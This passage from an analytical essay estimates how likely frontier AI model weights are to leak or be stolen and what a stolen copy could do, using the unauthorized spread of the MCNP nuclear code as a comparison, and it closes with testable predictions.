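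Keeping weights at fewer sites should still help prevent ordinary leaks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes limiting a model to the data centre where it was trained and perhaps a few others, so that other countries could monitor how its owner uses it. Those countries would also need a way to check the security themselves, and security that can keep out the most capable governments could take many years to build.

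### File size and hardware

At one byte each, 1.05 trillion weights take up 8.4 trillion bits. Copying them over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 2.3 hours, compared with 18 seconds for MCNP5 and its data.

A two-hour transfer leaves enough time for an alarm to go off and for someone to cut the connection, unless the theft happens at night and nobody is watching. The limits on outgoing data described earlier would stretch the transfer to months. The size of the weights is less of an obstacle to an insider with a disk. RSICC's *MCNP6.2* describes that release as a set of three DVDs. The weights would fill more than 220 DVDs, but they would also fit on one 2-terabyte portable drive.

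Hardware is a bigger obstacle. MCNP6.2 runs on "most systems", according to RSICC. The imaginary model needs 1,050 GB of fast memory just to hold its weights, or at least fourteen AI chips with 80 GB each. A government or a large company has those, and a criminal group could rent them. MCNP probably spread within Iran through students who copied it from friends and ran it on laptops, but they could not do that with this model. So if weights of this size leaked, far fewer people could use them than can use a leaked copy of MCNP.

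China's chip shortage could also limit a thief there. According to Transformer, DeepSeek's chief executive expects the shortage to last at least three years, longer than closed models have recently kept their lead over open ones.

### Keeping the file and selling the answers

An MCNP licensee has a copy of the code on her own computer that she could leak, while a customer of Claude or ChatGPT receives only the model's answers. Even a dishonest customer has no file to pass on, so customers don't count towards n. This is the main reason not to expect closed weights to leak as MCNP did. RSICC's cloud server also gives users results without a copy of the code, but only a small share of RSICC's users get MCNP that way.

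Running the model remotely also lets its owner watch for misuse. Anthropic found, banned and reported accounts that were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Nobody could do that for a model running on a stranger's hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says stolen weights would carry risks similar to those of open weights, potentially without any of the mitigations.

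People with only remote access to a model can still copy some of its abilities through distillation. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports.

Criminals also steal access by taking over a company's account with an AI provider and reselling the use of it, which investigators call "LLMjacking". Greig reports that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and totals of up to $1 million before somebody revoked the access and ended the theft.

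### Does a stolen model go out of date?

Old versions of MCNP stay useful for a long time because the physics doesn't change, so a hospital physicist can often do without the 39 new features and 172 bug fixes and improvements that RSICC lists for MCNP6.2.

AI models lose their lead much faster. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index of ability, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a score that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed in November 2025.

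Newer figures for particular skills are longer. They come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and, for one measurement of hacking ability, from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Measured by | Published | Ability | Lag of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall index | 4 months |
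| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the gap is growing. AISI's earlier figure for hacking was 6 to 10 months, so by that measure the gap has shrunk. The true lag may be longer than any of these figures. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and estimated that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that poor hosting of open models may explain some of the difference. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but was significantly worse than the strongest closed American models.

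Suppose the real lag is six months. A thief who gets a model on the day it's finished is six months ahead of someone who waits for an equally good open model, and a thief who needs four months to steal it is only two months ahead. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". An advantage of years seems too long for general ability at the present lag, but it could become realistic if companies stopped publishing strong open weights.

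The lag only affects how the stolen model compares with newer ones. It can still do everything it could do on the day of the theft. If it can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, it will still be able to in ten years, just as an old copy of MCNP still calculates neutron transport correctly. A thief could also train it further and remove its safeguards.

A stolen model that crosses a danger threshold keeps its full ability, though it may do less harm as defences improve. The harm is most likely to fall in hacking, because software companies fix the flaws that an older model can find. In biology, defences such as new vaccines and checks on DNA orders take more time, so an old model could stay dangerous for much longer.

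The theft also makes less difference once an open model has the same ability. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Someone who wants to do this no longer needs to steal a model. Even perfect security around closed weights would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability only until an open model had it too. A six-month delay could still be valuable if software companies and governments used the time to prepare.

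### Would published papers reveal a stolen model?

Unauthorized use of MCNP came to light because researchers named the program in their papers. They had little reason to hide it, since journals expect authors to describe their methods and thousands of people use MCNP lawfully. A group with stolen weights would have strong reasons to hide that it was using them, and could rename the model.

A paper from Iran that names a closed model would also be weaker evidence of an unauthorized copy than one that names MCNPX. The researchers could have used the ordinary service through a foreign reseller or a friend's account, which might break the company's rules but wouldn't mean that anyone had the weights.

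Some experiments require a model's weights, such as measuring what happens inside the model as it answers or changing individual weights to see what breaks. If researchers with no connection to the developer published such an experiment on a closed model, the paper would be good evidence of a leak, though a careful thief wouldn't publish such work.

Users might also recognize a stolen model by its answers, as they did with Mistral's leaked model. But a model distilled from Claude would answer like Claude too, so similar answers can't show whether a company stole the weights or only trained on the outputs.

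### Five predictions

1. If a developer gives complete weights to a thousand or more outsiders, somebody without permission will be running them within a year. This is the safest prediction, because it depends on the part of the MCNP record that resembles LLaMA. Three such releases in a row with no sign of an unauthorized copy after two years would refute it.

2. If a company keeps its weights at a few sites and sells only answers, the first confirmed loss of complete weights will come through an employee, a supplier or a break-in. A customer who reconstructed the complete weights by using the service normally would refute this.

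3. If open weights stay within a year of the best closed models, universities and companies that can't get access to closed models will mostly use open weights, not stolen ones. The MCNP record points the other way, since Iranian researchers kept using MCNPX when Geant4 was free. But they had years of work invested in MCNP models, while switching from one AI model to another is often easy. A survey that found more stolen closed models than open ones in use at such places would refute this.

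4. If someone posts a closed model's weights publicly, most of the people running it will have moved to newer open models within two years. A few may keep it for tasks that newer models refuse. The prediction is wrong if the leaked model is still among the most widely used downloadable models after two years.

5. If a government steals weights for its own use, the public will first hear of it from the victim, an intelligence agency or a court case. Outside researchers could refute this by proving the theft first, from published papers or from the answers a product gives.

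### How much can one case show?

The best objection is that we can't estimate the most important number, the rate p, from the MCNP record. Suppose we knew that at least one copy had leaked. The chance of that was 91% if p was 1 in 10,000, and nearly 100% if p was 1 in 1,000. The leak therefore favours the higher rate by only 1.1 to 1, although the two rates differ tenfold.

For weights held at five sites, the risk of a leak depends heavily on p, the chance that any one site leaks in a year. If p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak in three years is 1.5%, and if p is 20%, it is 96%. The MCNP record does not help to choose between these values, because RSICC sends the program to people's own computers and has never tried to guard it at five sites.

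MCNP is also an obvious program to study because there is evidence that it leaked. If a restricted program never leaked, there would be no papers from barred countries using it, and it would attract little attention. American weapons laboratories have classified codes they don't distribute to universities or foreign companies. Those would be a much closer comparison for guarded weights, but if a foreign government had stolen one, neither side would be likely to announce it.

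The objection is right about the chance of a first leak, so predictions of that chance for guarded weights should be based on evidence about security, not on MCNP. It is weaker against predictions about what happens after a leak, because a copy from a guarded data centre works as well as one from a student's laptop.
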